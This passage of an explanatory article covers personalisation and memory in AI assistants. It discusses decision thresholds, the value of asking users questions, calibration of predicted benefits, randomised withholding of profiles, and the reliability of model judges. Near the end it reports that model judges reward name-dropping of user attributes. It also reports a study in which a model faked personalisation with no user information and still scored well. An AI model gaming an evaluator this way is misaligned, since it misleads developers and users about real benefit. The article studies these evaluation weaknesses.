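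The two features with the largest weights were the number of headings and the length of the answer, neither of which concerns memory. People were more likely to prefer the answer with memory if it had more headings and if it was longer. The next two features were how relevant the memories were to the question and whether the answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user, which counted against it. The three memory features predicted 62.5% of choices on their own, and the other nine predicted 67.0%. An assistant trained with this reward model might therefore learn to write longer answers with more headings as well as to use memory better.

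Most of the features describe finished answers, so the assistant has to write both versions before it can choose. This doubles the writing but still spares the user a bad answer. Of the five most influential features, only the relevance of the memories is available before the assistant writes anything.

The reward model is most useful when it is confident. On the quarter of pairs where its prediction was furthest from 50%, it was right 88.8% of the time. But it predicts only which answer a user will prefer, and the threshold rule also depends on how strongly they prefer it. A 60% chance that someone prefers the personalised answer is enough for a choice between two styles of explanation, but not if the other 40% would get dangerous advice.

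The study also tried a much simpler method: telling the assistant to use memories only when they would meaningfully improve the answer. People then preferred the answer with memory in 43% of comparisons and the one without in 41%. When the instructions encouraged the assistant to use personal context whenever possible, the figures were 35% and 49%. The cautious instruction apparently helped, but people still often preferred the answer without memory. The researchers had selected pairs of answers that differed greatly because of memory, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use.

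### Asking the user

When the assistant is unsure about the user, it can ask. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the value of a question as the expected improvement in the answer minus the cost of the interruption, *c*:

net value = Σ P(*y*) maxₐ E[*v*(*a*) | *y*] − maxₐ E[*v*(*a*)] − *c*.

The sum runs over the possible replies *y*, and the assistant picks the best answer given each reply. It asks the question with the highest net value, or answers without asking if no question has a positive net value.

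In the Git example, the value of asking depends on what the assistant already believes. The table gives this value for users who reply truthfully, before subtracting the burden of asking.

| Chance that the user is experienced | Best answer without asking | Average rating without asking | Average rating after asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Explanation | 7.4 | 8.3 | 0.9 |
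| 56% | Explanation | 6.9 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| 79% | Command | 8.0 | 8.8 | 0.8 |

The first clue that the user is experienced nearly doubles the value of asking, because it makes the choice between the two answers almost even. The second clue more than halves that value. If a question causes the user one point of annoyance, the assistant should ask when the chance that the user is experienced is between 33% and 75%. It should send the explanation below that range and the command above it. Horvitz described the same pattern for LookOut, with one threshold between doing nothing and asking, and another between asking and acting.

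Some systems ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level, regardless of the stakes. Dong and colleagues compared this fixed rule with their own method on a guessing game that mixed animals, worth 1 point each, with medical diagnoses, worth 10. When each question carried the same penalty in both tasks, their method kept asking about the diagnosis for several rounds after the fixed rule would have stopped. The table compares the method's overall score, after subtracting these penalties, with that of the best rival at each penalty level. The researchers tuned the rivals by trying nine settings.

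| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (asks nothing) |

The method did better than its rivals when the penalty for each question was low, but worse when it was high. At the highest penalty, it would have scored better by asking nothing. With accurate probabilities, the formula should not select questions that lose points on average, so the model probably overestimated how much information the answers would provide. The experiment also applied the same penalty to every question, although a fifth question probably annoys people more than the first.

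Asking is less valuable if the user can easily correct a wrong guess. Suppose a Git user has a 56% chance of being experienced, and having to request the other answer lowers a user's score by 1.5 points. If the assistant sends the command straight away, the 44% who are beginners will ask for the explanation, which lowers the average score by about 0.7 points. Asking a question first would lower every user's score by one point. The assistant should therefore send the command, even though the explanation would be the better choice if corrections were impossible. This reasoning doesn't apply to a nut allergy, because the user might not notice the mistake until after eating.

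*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes user corrections in the calculation. The system generates several guesses at what the user wants, simulates how the user would reply to a question and correct an answer, and asks only if asking has the higher value after costs. When simulated users could correct its answers, it asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, while the other methods needed more. Models that reasoned for longer tended to ask less, so longer reasoning did not replace the calculation.

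In a second test, an assistant cooked for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The system satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The system had seen examples of other users' preferences. Without them, it satisfied about half of preferences, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but asked an eleventh as many questions.

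How much a question burdens the user also depends on when it comes. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did their tasks. LookOut waited longer before offering help with long messages, since users needed time to read them.

Both value-of-information methods calculate only one step ahead, so they leave out the value of a reply that the assistant can store. If there is a 30% chance that the user has used Git, asking about it gains 0.9 points but carries a 1-point penalty for interrupting, so it isn't worthwhile for a single question. If the user will ask ten such questions and the assistant remembers the reply, asking once gains 9 points for the same penalty.

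## Why ratings of expected benefit are hard to calibrate

The rules for showing a suggestion, personalising an answer or asking a question all lead to bad choices if their inputs are wrong. For example, Gumbo shows the suggestion with a benefit of 8, a false-positive penalty of 4 and a false-negative penalty of 2 if its chance of being useful is above 0.29. If the model estimates that chance at 0.5 when it is really 0.2, Gumbo shows a suggestion it should have withheld.

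| Chance that the suggestion is useful | Value of showing it | Value of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (stated) | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.2 (true) | −1.6 | −0.4 |

Gumbo would show the suggestion because its estimated score is 3 points better than silence, but the actual score would be 1.2 points worse. If the true chance were 0.35, the same overstatement would do no harm, because the true and estimated chances would both be above the threshold.

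Calibration means that stated values agree with actual ones, and it applies separately to the user and to the benefit. An assistant is calibrated about the user if, for example, 70% of the attributes it assigns them with 70% confidence are correct. It is calibrated about the benefit if answers with a predicted gain of one point are, on average, one point better than generic ones.

An assistant can be well calibrated about who a user is and still misjudge how much that knowledge will improve its answer. Suppose it is 95% sure that a user is a Java developer, and 95% of the claims it makes with that confidence are true. It predicts that examples in Java will raise the user's rating of an explanation by two points, but ratings rise by only 0.2, a tenth of what it predicted.

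### Confidence about the user

Shaikh and colleagues tested Gumbo's user models in two ways. In the first test, 18 people each exported their last 200 emails. The system read each person's emails in order and inferred attributes, such as being a frequent traveller. Each person then marked ten of the attributes inferred by the full system as accurate or inaccurate. In the second test, the five people who tried Gumbo judged attributes it had inferred from their screens.

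The researchers measured calibration with the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the statement is accurate, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, but a score is hard to interpret alone because it also depends on how many statements are accurate. A useful comparison is a forecaster who always states the overall accuracy rate, *p*, and therefore scores *p*(1 − *p*).

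| Source | People | Accurate attributes | Brier score | Score of the constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 18 | 76% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Screen | 5 | 79% | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Shaikh and colleagues call the system well calibrated in both tests. The email score is about as good as the constant forecast's, and the difference is well within the 0.03 margin of error. The screen score is much worse than the constant forecast's, and worse than the 0.25 a system would get by always saying 50%. A system would score 0.28 if it gave every attribute a confidence of 45% and 79% of them were accurate.

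The researchers attribute most of the error to underconfidence. That fits their prompt, which told the model to be conservative and to reserve scores of 8 to 10 for explicit, direct evidence. The scores are still informative, since people confirmed every email attribute that had the highest confidence. Letting the system look up related attributes before revising its beliefs also helped a great deal. Without this step, the email score was 0.36, although accuracy was almost the same.

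Shaikh and colleagues prefer underconfidence to overconfidence because a system that wrongly assumes it knows someone loses their trust. Which error is safer depends on what the user would get otherwise. If the alternative is silence, as in the first table, stating 0.2 when the truth is 0.5 loses 3 points, while stating 0.5 when the truth is 0.2 loses only 1.2. If the alternative is a good generic answer, for which the threshold was 0.83, stating 0.6 when the truth is 0.9 loses 0.8 points, while stating 0.9 when the truth is 0.6 loses 2.8. Underconfidence is therefore a sensible bias when an assistant is answering questions, but a harmful one when it has to speak first.

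These tests are too small to settle how well calibrated such systems are. The email test covered 180 attributes, or about 18 for each of the ten confidence levels if they were evenly spread. At that size, an observed accuracy of 76% has a margin of error of about 20 points. The researchers also chose attributes to cover the range of confidence levels, so 76% is not the accuracy of everything the system stored. Most of the 18 participants came from an academic institution. One participant found that the system had taken an attribute from a phishing email and given it fairly high confidence.

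Predictions about a user can become much better calibrated when the correct answers eventually become known. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) had language models predict whether readers of RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site, would like or dislike a comment. The models saw between 3 and 71 of each reader's earlier reactions. The table shows the results for Ministral 3 8B, a small model, before and after training on 57,185 reactions from other readers.

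| Method | Correct predictions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's past share of likes | 59% | 0.248 |
| Model before training | 54% | 0.294 |
| Model after training | 76% | 0.162 |

Before training, the model's average confidence was 75% when it was right and 72% when it was wrong, so its confidence barely indicated whether it was right. Always stating 61%, the overall share of likes, would have scored about 0.24, better than the model and slightly better than the reader's own record. Training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 20 percentage points to less than one. The 8B model was more accurate than a 3B version but worse calibrated, so a larger model was not a substitute for training. The study covers one website and one family of small models, but it shows that a model can learn how confident to be from recorded outcomes such as likes. The gain from personalising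 an answer usually isn't recorded, which makes ratings of it harder to calibrate this way.

### Why the gain leaves no record

The gain is how much better the personalised answer is than the generic one, and the user normally sees only one of them. If someone rates a personalised answer 8 out of 10, the rating doesn't show whether the generic answer would also have received an 8. *Calibration Error for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Xu and Yadlowsky, 2022) describes the same difficulty in medicine, where researchers see how a patient does with a treatment or without it, but never both. People can compare two answers side by side in a study, but few would want to do so for every question they ask.

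Users also give feedback only on suggestions the system shows them. In Gumbo, they can give any suggestion they see a thumbs up or down, which lets them object when the model overrates one. They never see the suggestions it underrates, so nobody corrects those low ratings. The false-negative cost is even harder to check because it concerns what happens when the assistant says nothing.

Gumbo turns each user reaction into a sentence about what the user liked or disliked and treats it as another observation about the person. This may improve the user model, but it does not directly correct the benefit ratings, because no step compares a rating of 8, for example, with how helpful the suggestion turned out to be.

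A single user supplies too few ratings to measure how much using their profile improves answers. Suppose someone's ratings vary from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 2 points, and half of the answers use their profile. After *N* ratings, the standard error of the estimated gain is 4/√*N*. Distinguishing a half-point gain from zero requires a standard error of about 0.25, which takes about 256 ratings. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, each person judged about 15 pairs of answers in half an hour of paid work. Those judgements were also noisy. When people repeated a comparison in which they had slightly preferred one answer, they chose the same answer only 59% of the time. An assistant therefore has to pool ratings from many people and shrink each person's estimate towards the average.

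The benefit scores have no fixed unit. Gumbo's prompt defines 1 as "not beneficial" and 10 as "highly beneficial", and uses a similar scale for disruption. The decision rule adds and subtracts these scores as if a point of benefit were worth the same as a point of disruption. If a point of benefit is worth only half as much, the benefit of 8 in the example should count as 4, which raises the threshold from 0.29 to 0.40. The scale also starts at 1, so the model cannot give a suggestion a benefit of zero or less.

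Ratings of expected benefit are hard to calibrate because no count of outcomes can show that a rating of 8 was correct, whereas anyone can check a probability of 0.8 by counting how often events given that probability happen. Developers can solve this by asking for a prediction in a unit they can later observe, such as minutes saved or points on the user's own rating.

Models also appear to overrate the benefit of personal knowledge. In the comparisons where people had a strong preference, they chose the answer written with memory 45% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time, and Skywork, a ready-made reward model, chose it 81% of the time. Both models judged finished answers, which should be easier than predicting the benefit before writing an answer.

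### The optimiser's curse

Even if a model had no tendency to overestimate gains, its predicted gains for the answers it chose would be too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, they should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate happens to be too high, so overestimates are more common among the chosen options than among all options.

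Suppose personalisation makes no difference to anyone, and the assistant's predicted gains contain random errors with a standard deviation of one point. Half of the predictions will be positive, and the assistant will personalise those answers. Their predicted gain will average 0.8 points, even though their actual gain is zero.

Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose estimates also had errors with a standard deviation of 1. The figures come from their 2007 correction, which replaced results that a simulation error had made too low.

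| Distance between the options' true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The overestimate is largest when the options are about equally good, as they are when the generic answer is nearly as good as the personalised one.

Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) discusses a version closer to the assistant's problem, in which someone chooses between two options separately for each of many groups. Choosing the option with the higher estimate in each group can still be a reasonable policy. The mistake is to add up the winning estimates and treat the total as the value of the policy. A company that valued its memory feature by adding up predicted gains would make this mistake.

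The curse can occur even when predictions are unbiased, because unbiased predictions are not necessarily calibrated. Predictions are unbiased if, among requests with a true gain of one point, the average prediction is one point. They are calibrated if, among requests with a predicted gain of one point, the average true gain is one point. Only calibration protects the assistant, because it has to estimate the true gain from the prediction.

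Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian methods to shrink the estimates toward the prior mean before choosing. Suppose true gains average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1. The weight on each prediction is 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2, so a predicted gain of 2 points becomes 0.4. If delay and lost privacy reduce the benefit of using the profile by half a point, the assistant should use it only when the original prediction is above 2.5.

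### When predictions of harm are worse than the base rate

Past gains may predict future gains poorly, even when they are fully observed. *HB-PVI* (Olayinka, 2026) studied software that recognises everyday activities from smartphone motion sensors. This task is very different from answering questions, but a researcher can run the personalised and general versions on the same recordings and measure the gain for each person.

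The study covered 47 people and four ways of adapting a general model to a new person, using up to ten labelled examples from that person. A statistical model predicted each person's gain from 19 measurements, such as how uncertain the general model was and how varied the examples were. Olayinka tested these predictions on people whose data was not used to fit the model.

For all four methods, the predicted probabilities of harm (a negative gain) had a worse Brier score than always predicting the overall rate of harm. The predictions for one method scored 0.269, compared with 0.229 for the overall rate, and those for another scored 0.234, compared with 0.165. The overall rate had a small advantage because it was calculated from the test results, but with 47 people that should account for only about 0.005 of the difference. For the method that changed most of the model, the cases with the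 highest predicted risk of harm (about 88%) had the lowest actual rate (about 13%). The predictions for the most successful method also overstated the chance of a worthwhile benefit.

The system personalised only if a worthwhile gain was at least 90% likely and harm at most 10% likely. With the study's main settings, no one met both conditions, so the system used the general model for everybody. This avoided harm from personalisation but did not identify who was at risk.

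One likely reason is that the effects were small. The general model already had an average F1 of 0.904, and the best method raised it by only 0.002 after ten examples. Individual changes with that method ranged from −0.027 to 0.017. Knowing about a user's kidney disease makes a much larger difference to an answer about painkillers, and that difference may be easier to predict. But many of an assistant's choices involve small improvements to an already good answer, and for those the study is a reason to doubt predicted gains until someone has tested them.

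### Testing predictions by withholding the profile

A developer can test predicted gains by randomly withholding the user model from some answers. Before each random choice, the assistant records the gain it predicts from using the user model, in points on the rating scale that users will see. The test has to include requests with low predicted gains, because otherwise underestimates would go unnoticed. For an assistant like Gumbo, this means occasionally showing suggestions that the rule would hide and hiding some that it would show.

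No user sees both answers, but randomisation makes the requests answered with the profile and those answered without it alike on average. The developer sorts the requests into bins by predicted gain and, within each bin, subtracts the average rating without the profile from the average rating with it. The example below uses invented ratings out of ten.

| Predicted gain | Average rating with the profile | Average rating without it | Observed gain |
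|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 7.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 6.3 | 1.5 |

The predictions rank the requests correctly but are much too high. The developer can replace each prediction with the gain observed in its bin, so that a 2 becomes 0.6, and then check the corrected scores on new requests. If the drawbacks of using the profile amount to half a point, the assistant should use it only when the original prediction is 2 or more. This correction also deals with the optimiser's curse, because it is based on the actual gain among requests with a given prediction.

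This takes a lot of data. For the bin in the second row, distinguishing a gain of 0.2 from zero takes about 1,600 rated answers, assuming the same spread of ratings as before. Using more bins gives a finer correction but leaves fewer ratings in each. Withholding the profile from one request in ten, instead of half, spares most users a worse answer but needs nearly three times as many ratings for the same precision.

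When groups are unequal or the bins are small, the calculation needs more care. Xu and Yadlowsky give each case a score whose average equals the gain. The score is *Y*/π for an answer that uses the profile and −*Y*/(1 − π) for one that doesn't, where *Y* is the rating and π is the share of answers that use the profile. Because these scores vary widely, Xu and Yadlowsky also recommend a version that first subtracts a predicted value from each rating.

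The obvious measure of calibration error, the average squared difference between predicted and observed gains, overstates the error. Chance makes observed gains differ from even perfect predictions, and these differences can't cancel out once they are squared. In Xu and Yadlowsky's simulations with perfectly calibrated predictions, this measure averaged 0.22 for 500 people and 0.05 for 4,000, although the true error was zero. Their corrected version, which compares each case with the average of the other cases in its bin, was within 0.01 of zero.

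They also warn against testing only whether a model is perfectly calibrated. A small trial will often fail to detect an error, and that failure does not mean the error is small. A developer should decide how large an error is tolerable and collect enough data to show that the model's error is smaller than that.

Xu and Yadlowsky analysed 640,000 users from a trial in which the advertising company Criteo randomly stopped targeting some users with adverts. They fitted two models on half of the users and tested them on the rest, divided into ten bins. The adverts raised the share of users who made a purchase or similar response by 0.12 percentage points on average. One model was designed to predict the difference that adverts make, and its typical calibration error was at most 0.09 points. The other predicted each user's response with and without adverts, then subtracted one from the other.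 Its error could have been as high as 0.26 points, more than twice the average effect. An assistant that rates a personalised answer and a generic answer separately and then subtracts works like the second model, so it may be better to train it to predict the difference directly.

A developer should not withhold a user's nut allergy from an assistant that is planning dinner, so for facts that affect safety, the assistant needs other evidence, such as clinicians' judgements. Existing switches for turning off memory can't replace random withholding, because people who choose to turn memory off may ask different questions. Withholding will also overstate the gain for users who have come to rely on memory. A correction may stop working when the developer changes the model, so some withholding has to continue.

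A predictor that gives everyone the same value can be well calibrated and still fail to show who benefits, as *Causal isotonic calibration for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2023) notes. If every bin in the table had an observed gain of 0.3, the corrected score would be 0.3 for every request. The developer would know the average gain from using the profile, but the score would not show which answers to personalise.

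## Measuring the benefit afterwards: users, annotators and model judges

A rater in a study can see answers written with and without a user's profile, whereas a user whose profile is randomly withheld sees only one. The model answers the same request both ways, and the rater says which answer is better. Because both answers have the same question and rater, differences in question difficulty or rater strictness don't affect the result, so this method needs far fewer ratings than comparing answers across different questions and raters.

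*Not Forgotten* (2026) describes such a comparison for a robot head called Kim. Participants first gave information about themselves and later watched videos of the robot's replies. In the condition without memory, everyone saw the same video, in which the robot suggested ordering pizza. With memory, the robot used what the participant had said and might suggest ramen instead.

If people prefer the ramen video, that may be because the assistant knew about the user, or just because ramen is a less obvious suggestion than pizza. A third answer, written with another person's profile, can separate the two explanations. The table shows two possible outcomes, with invented ratings out of ten.

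| Answer written with | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Another person's profile | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| The user's own profile | 7.4 | 7.4 |

In outcome A, the profile improves the answer by 0.9 points, but anyone else's profile would improve it as much. The developer could get the same improvement by making the generic answer more specific. In outcome B, the match between profile and user matters. The gain over the generic answer is still 0.9 points. The gap between the right and wrong profiles is larger, at 1.9 points, because the wrong profile makes the answer worse than the generic one.

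Raters should not know which answer used the profile, in case they expect it to be better. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) gave its model judge this information, then repeated 200 cases with the labels removed and the answers shuffled. The judge gave the same verdict in 95% of them, and the ten changes were split equally between the two directions. Even without labels, raters can identify the personalised answer if it begins "Given your interest in machine learning...". *Tailored to you* (2026) instructed its model to use a summary of past chats without saying that it had one.

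Users are the best judges of whether an answer fits, but they may also enjoy being remembered. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) reports a field study of a chatbot for managing stress. One group's chatbot remembered data from a wearable device, and 40.7% of that group praised its memory or use of data. Nobody in the other group did, as expected if their chatbot had no such memory. More informatively, the group with memory praised tailored responses about three times as often. They also wrote more about their bodies, but the groups did not differ significantly in how many distress or emotion words they used.

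### What strangers and users preferred

Zhang and colleagues asked strangers to compare generic and personalised answers. Five models wrote the personalised answers using only attributes that people had already marked as relevant, so over-selection can't explain the results. Three annotators saw the user's attributes, the request and both answers in random order. They rated their preference given each attribute, from 1 (strongly prefer the generic answer) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one). The 80 items contained 367 attributes, which gave 1,101 ratings.

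The annotators rated 54.6% of personalised answers 3 or lower, meaning no better than the generic answer. This figure includes ties, so personalisation didn't necessarily make most answers worse. The average rating was 3.18, slightly in favour of personalising. Answers by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged just above 3, and those by Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 averaged below 3.

Strangers might undervalue an answer that the user would have liked, but the results were no better when people judged answers to their own past questions in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. With ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, and rated the two about the same in the rest. They chose the answer with memory more often than the one without when GPT or Claude wrote the answers, and less often when Gemini did.

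Rating one attribute at a time also has the drawback that annotators never have to weigh attributes against each other. An annotator may judge one answer better for a Java developer and worse for someone who likes brevity, without deciding which answer is better for a Java developer who likes brevity.

### What changes when the evaluator knows the user

In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested how much the verdict depends on what the evaluator knows. They took 1,000 requests from real conversations with a Chinese AI assistant, all from sessions where the user had given negative feedback. Each request came with a profile of seven broad traits: age, region, schooling, stage of life, the price of the user's phone, how much they used AI, and how often they liked or disliked answers.

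Seven assistants, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered every request with and without the profile. A reward model then compared the two answers. The researchers had trained it on cases in which a user asked for a second answer, assuming the second was better than the first. In a pilot, swapping the order of the answers changed the outcome of 9.3% of comparisons, so they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

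| What the evaluator saw | How often it preferred the answer written without the profile |
|---|---|
| No profile | 62.5% |
| A scrambled profile | about 59% |
| The user's own profile | 54.8% |

An evaluator that doesn't know the user therefore underrates personalised answers, in this case by 7.7 percentage points. Hong and colleagues attribute the difference to the match between profile and user, because scrambling the profile removed 57% of the difference. But some of the remaining 43% may come from seeing any profile at all, and some from scrambled profiles that were partly right, since many users share broad traits.

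Even when given the right profile, the evaluator chose the generic answer more often than not. The personalised answer won 50.2% of comparisons when there were no earlier messages, 42.7% after one earlier turn, 41.5% after two or three, and 39.6% after four or more. Presumably the profile helped less in longer conversations because the assistant could infer much of its content from the earlier messages.

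Personalised answers won 50.9% of comparisons on current affairs and 49.1% on travel, but only about 38% on law and on shopping. Results varied more between users than between topics. Personalised answers won 62.8% of comparisons for people who gave plenty of both likes and dislikes, and 61.3% for those who mostly gave dislikes, but under 40% for people who gave little or no feedback. People with little or no feedback made up 65.6% of the sample, and if all five feedback groups had been weighted equally, the overall figure would have been 49.9%. Their results are probably the least reliable, because people who rarely react to an answer rarely ask for a second one, so there was little data to train the reward model on.

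Length may explain part of the poor result. Six of the seven assistants wrote shorter answers when they had the profile, and the more an assistant shortened its answers, the lower the evaluator rated them (a correlation of 0.96). GPT-5.5, the exception, ranked sixth overall but was the only assistant whose answers improved with the profile in all five feedback groups. Users may want shorter answers, and wordiness was among the most common problems in the original conversations. The evaluator may therefore be penalising answers just for being short, and comparing answers of equal length would be more informative.

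The profiles also contained no specific facts like a nut allergy or a camera model. The study shows that knowing what kind of person is asking adds little, but it didn't test how much specific facts would add.

### Preference and performance in a timed exam

How much people like an answer may not match how much it helps them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, measured both preference and performance. They adapted a customer-data platform's assistant to its users' expertise. Novices got detailed, step-by-step explanations with little jargon, and experts got short, technical ones.

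Sixteen of the platform's users took part. Each had ten minutes to answer eight certification questions with the ordinary assistant and ten minutes for eight equally difficult questions with the adapted one. A coin toss decided which assistant came first. Three experts never used either assistant, which left 13 people. The table shows their scores on the questions for which they consulted an assistant.

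| Group | People | Ordinary assistant | Adapted assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5 | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| Intermediate users | 4 | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| Experts | 4 | 68.3% | 74.2% |
| Overall | 13 | 58.1% | 62.0% |

One question was worth at least 12.5 points of a person's score, so the overall gain of 3.9 points is less than a third of a question. Weighting each group's average by its size brings the gain closer to three points. With so few people, chance could easily produce a difference like this, and it may also explain the drop among intermediate users.

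The ratings were mixed as well. Participants rated the adapted assistant higher for helpfulness (3.08 out of 5, against 2.84) but lower for ease of understanding (3.46 against 3.61), and they found it more mentally demanding. Li and colleagues suggest that time pressure was the cause. The adapted assistant wrote longer answers for novices and took longer to produce them, and both are drawbacks when time is limited.

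To check this, the researchers asked four of the novices to compare the two assistants' answers to some of the novices' own questions, with no time limit. This time the novices found the adapted answer more helpful in 78.6% of comparisons and easier to understand in 85.7%, which would be 11 and 12 out of 14. A study that used only such comparisons would have reported a clear success, because it would have left out the waiting and most of the pressure to read quickly.

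The adapted assistant also changed how people arrived at their answers. The share who said it had given them the answer directly fell from 47.3% to 23.1%, while the share who worked the answer out from its response rose from 18.2% to 34.6%. This helps people who want to learn the platform but hinders those who just need the answer.

Li and colleagues based the adaptation on what participants had reported about their roles and experience. If the assistant had inferred expertise from their messages, it might have misjudged the novices, who often copied the wording of the exam questions and so wrote longer messages with more jargon than the experts did.

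### What invented users can and cannot show

Studies with people are slow, so many researchers invent the users. For *PersonaLens*, Zhao, Vania and colleagues (2025) built 1,500 profiles from the ages, religions and other demographic details of real people. A language model then made up each person's preferences and past interactions. In the test, one model plays the user and asks an assistant to do something, such as book a restaurant. Another model reads the conversation, decides whether the assistant completed the task, and rates from 1 to 4 how well it tailored its replies to that user.

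The table shows how Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, did on tasks in one domain when the researchers gave it different information about the user.

| Information given to the assistant | Tasks completed | Personalisation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 2.13 |
| Demographic details | 95.5% | 2.16 |
| Current situation, such as location and time | 95.7% | 2.20 |
| Summary of past interactions | 96.8% | 2.59 |

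Past interactions raised the personalisation score the most, but they hardly changed how many tasks the assistant completed. They raised completion more on tasks that spanned several domains, from 77.5% to 81.3%.

*Exploring the Potential of LLMs as Personalized Assistants* (Mok, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar benchmark, HiCUPID, which tests whether an assistant's response reflects what the user revealed in earlier conversations. A small model based on Llama 3.2 scores the responses, and the researchers say its scores closely match human preferences.

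These benchmarks measure whether an assistant can find a preference in a user's history and apply it. An assistant that can't do this won't personalise well for anyone, so the tests are useful for finding faults, but they can't show that a real person would be better off. In PersonaLens, the same invented preferences shape the past interactions, the simulated user's behaviour and the judge's standard, so applying those preferences is correct almost by definition. But a real person's profile may be wrong or out of date.

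Simulated users may also react differently from real ones. Hong and colleagues had 12 models continue real users' conversations, with and without examples of what real people had written. The examples made the wording more realistic for 11 of the 12 models, but only 3 of the 10 models with complete results got better at predicting explicit feedback such as likes and dislikes.

### The case for model judges

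The main argument for using a model as the judge is scale. Hong and colleagues cite a review of 548 user-experience studies with a median of 20 participants. Zhao and colleagues could score more than 4,000 conversations because no person had to read them all.

Model judges are also consistent. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), GPT-6 Luna judged the same pairs of answers repeatedly, and the scores from different samples of its choices correlated at 0.99. The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed that people are much less consistent. However, a judge with a fixed bias is also consistent, so a model's choices still have to match people's.

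In some studies, model judges agree closely with human annotators. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports that a model judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 90% of pairs, based on 419 human judgements. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and two annotators rate the severity of specific errors under the same detailed guidelines, and the ratings also agreed closely (a weighted kappa of 0.87).

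The judge had a fairly easy task in both studies. One used detailed guidelines, which leave less room for disagreement about whether an answer includes an irrelevant preference. In the other, annotators chose the answer that was "more personalized and useful", and a person and a model can agree on which answer is more personalised even if neither is better than a generic one.

Model judges agree less with people on harder questions. In PersonaLens, the judge's agreement with people was lowest on the personalisation score, the main thing the benchmark is meant to measure. The kappa was 0.52, compared with 0.75 among the people themselves.

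Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, found a similar weakness when they compared models on coding problems. Model judges agreed with graduate students 89% of the time on ordinary prompts. Agreement was lower on prompts rewritten to suit a particular user, though the sample was too small to settle the matter, and the rewritten prompts were the ones that changed the results. For an invented beginner, the judges preferred GPT-5.1 to a smaller model on 3% of ordinary prompts and 77% of rewritten ones. Neutral rewording raised this only to 6%, so rewording alone does not explain the change. It is unclear whether real beginners would agree with the judges.

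Some researchers use other models to check a model judge. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), a panel of models voted on whether GPT-4o had followed its instructions as a judge. This can catch failures to follow the instructions, but not a bias that all the models share.

### Where model judges go wrong

Zhang and colleagues gave the five models that had written the answers the same rating task as the annotators.

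| Judge | Average rating | Average above the neutral 3 | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | 0.18 | |
| Gemma 4 | 3.41 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 | 3.49 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 | 4.02 | 1.02 | 0.38 |

The low correlations are less of a concern because the annotators also disagreed with one another, with an average correlation of 0.325 between any two of them. By a standard formula, a fourth annotator who agreed with the others to that extent would correlate at about 0.44 with the average of the three. The best model judges therefore rank answers only a little worse than another annotator would.

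The inflated averages are a bigger problem. The advantage of personalised answers was two to six times as large in the models' ratings as in people's. Llama 3.3 had both the highest correlation and the most inflated average, so a judge that ranks answers relatively well can still greatly exaggerate the gain. Even reward models that the researchers trained on the human ratings reached correlations of only about 0.3.

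One cause is name-dropping, where an answer mentions a user attribute without really using it. Several of the judges gave higher ratings to answers that mentioned an attribute, while people rated them almost the same as other answers (a difference of 0.03 points). The models that mentioned attributes most often in their own answers also tended to reward mentions most as judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across only five models. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned attributes in only 5% of its answers and, as a judge, rated answers that mentioned them 0.39 points lower, which was harsher than people were. A developer who uses the same model as writer and judge is therefore likely to miss that model's faults.

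A model can score well on personalisation without knowing anything about the user. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) told Qwen3.5-27B to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. A model judge then rated how personalised the answers were, from 1 to 10.

| Instruction to the writer | Overall quality | Personalisation, judge sees no profile | Personalisation, judge sees a random profile |
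|---|---|---|---|
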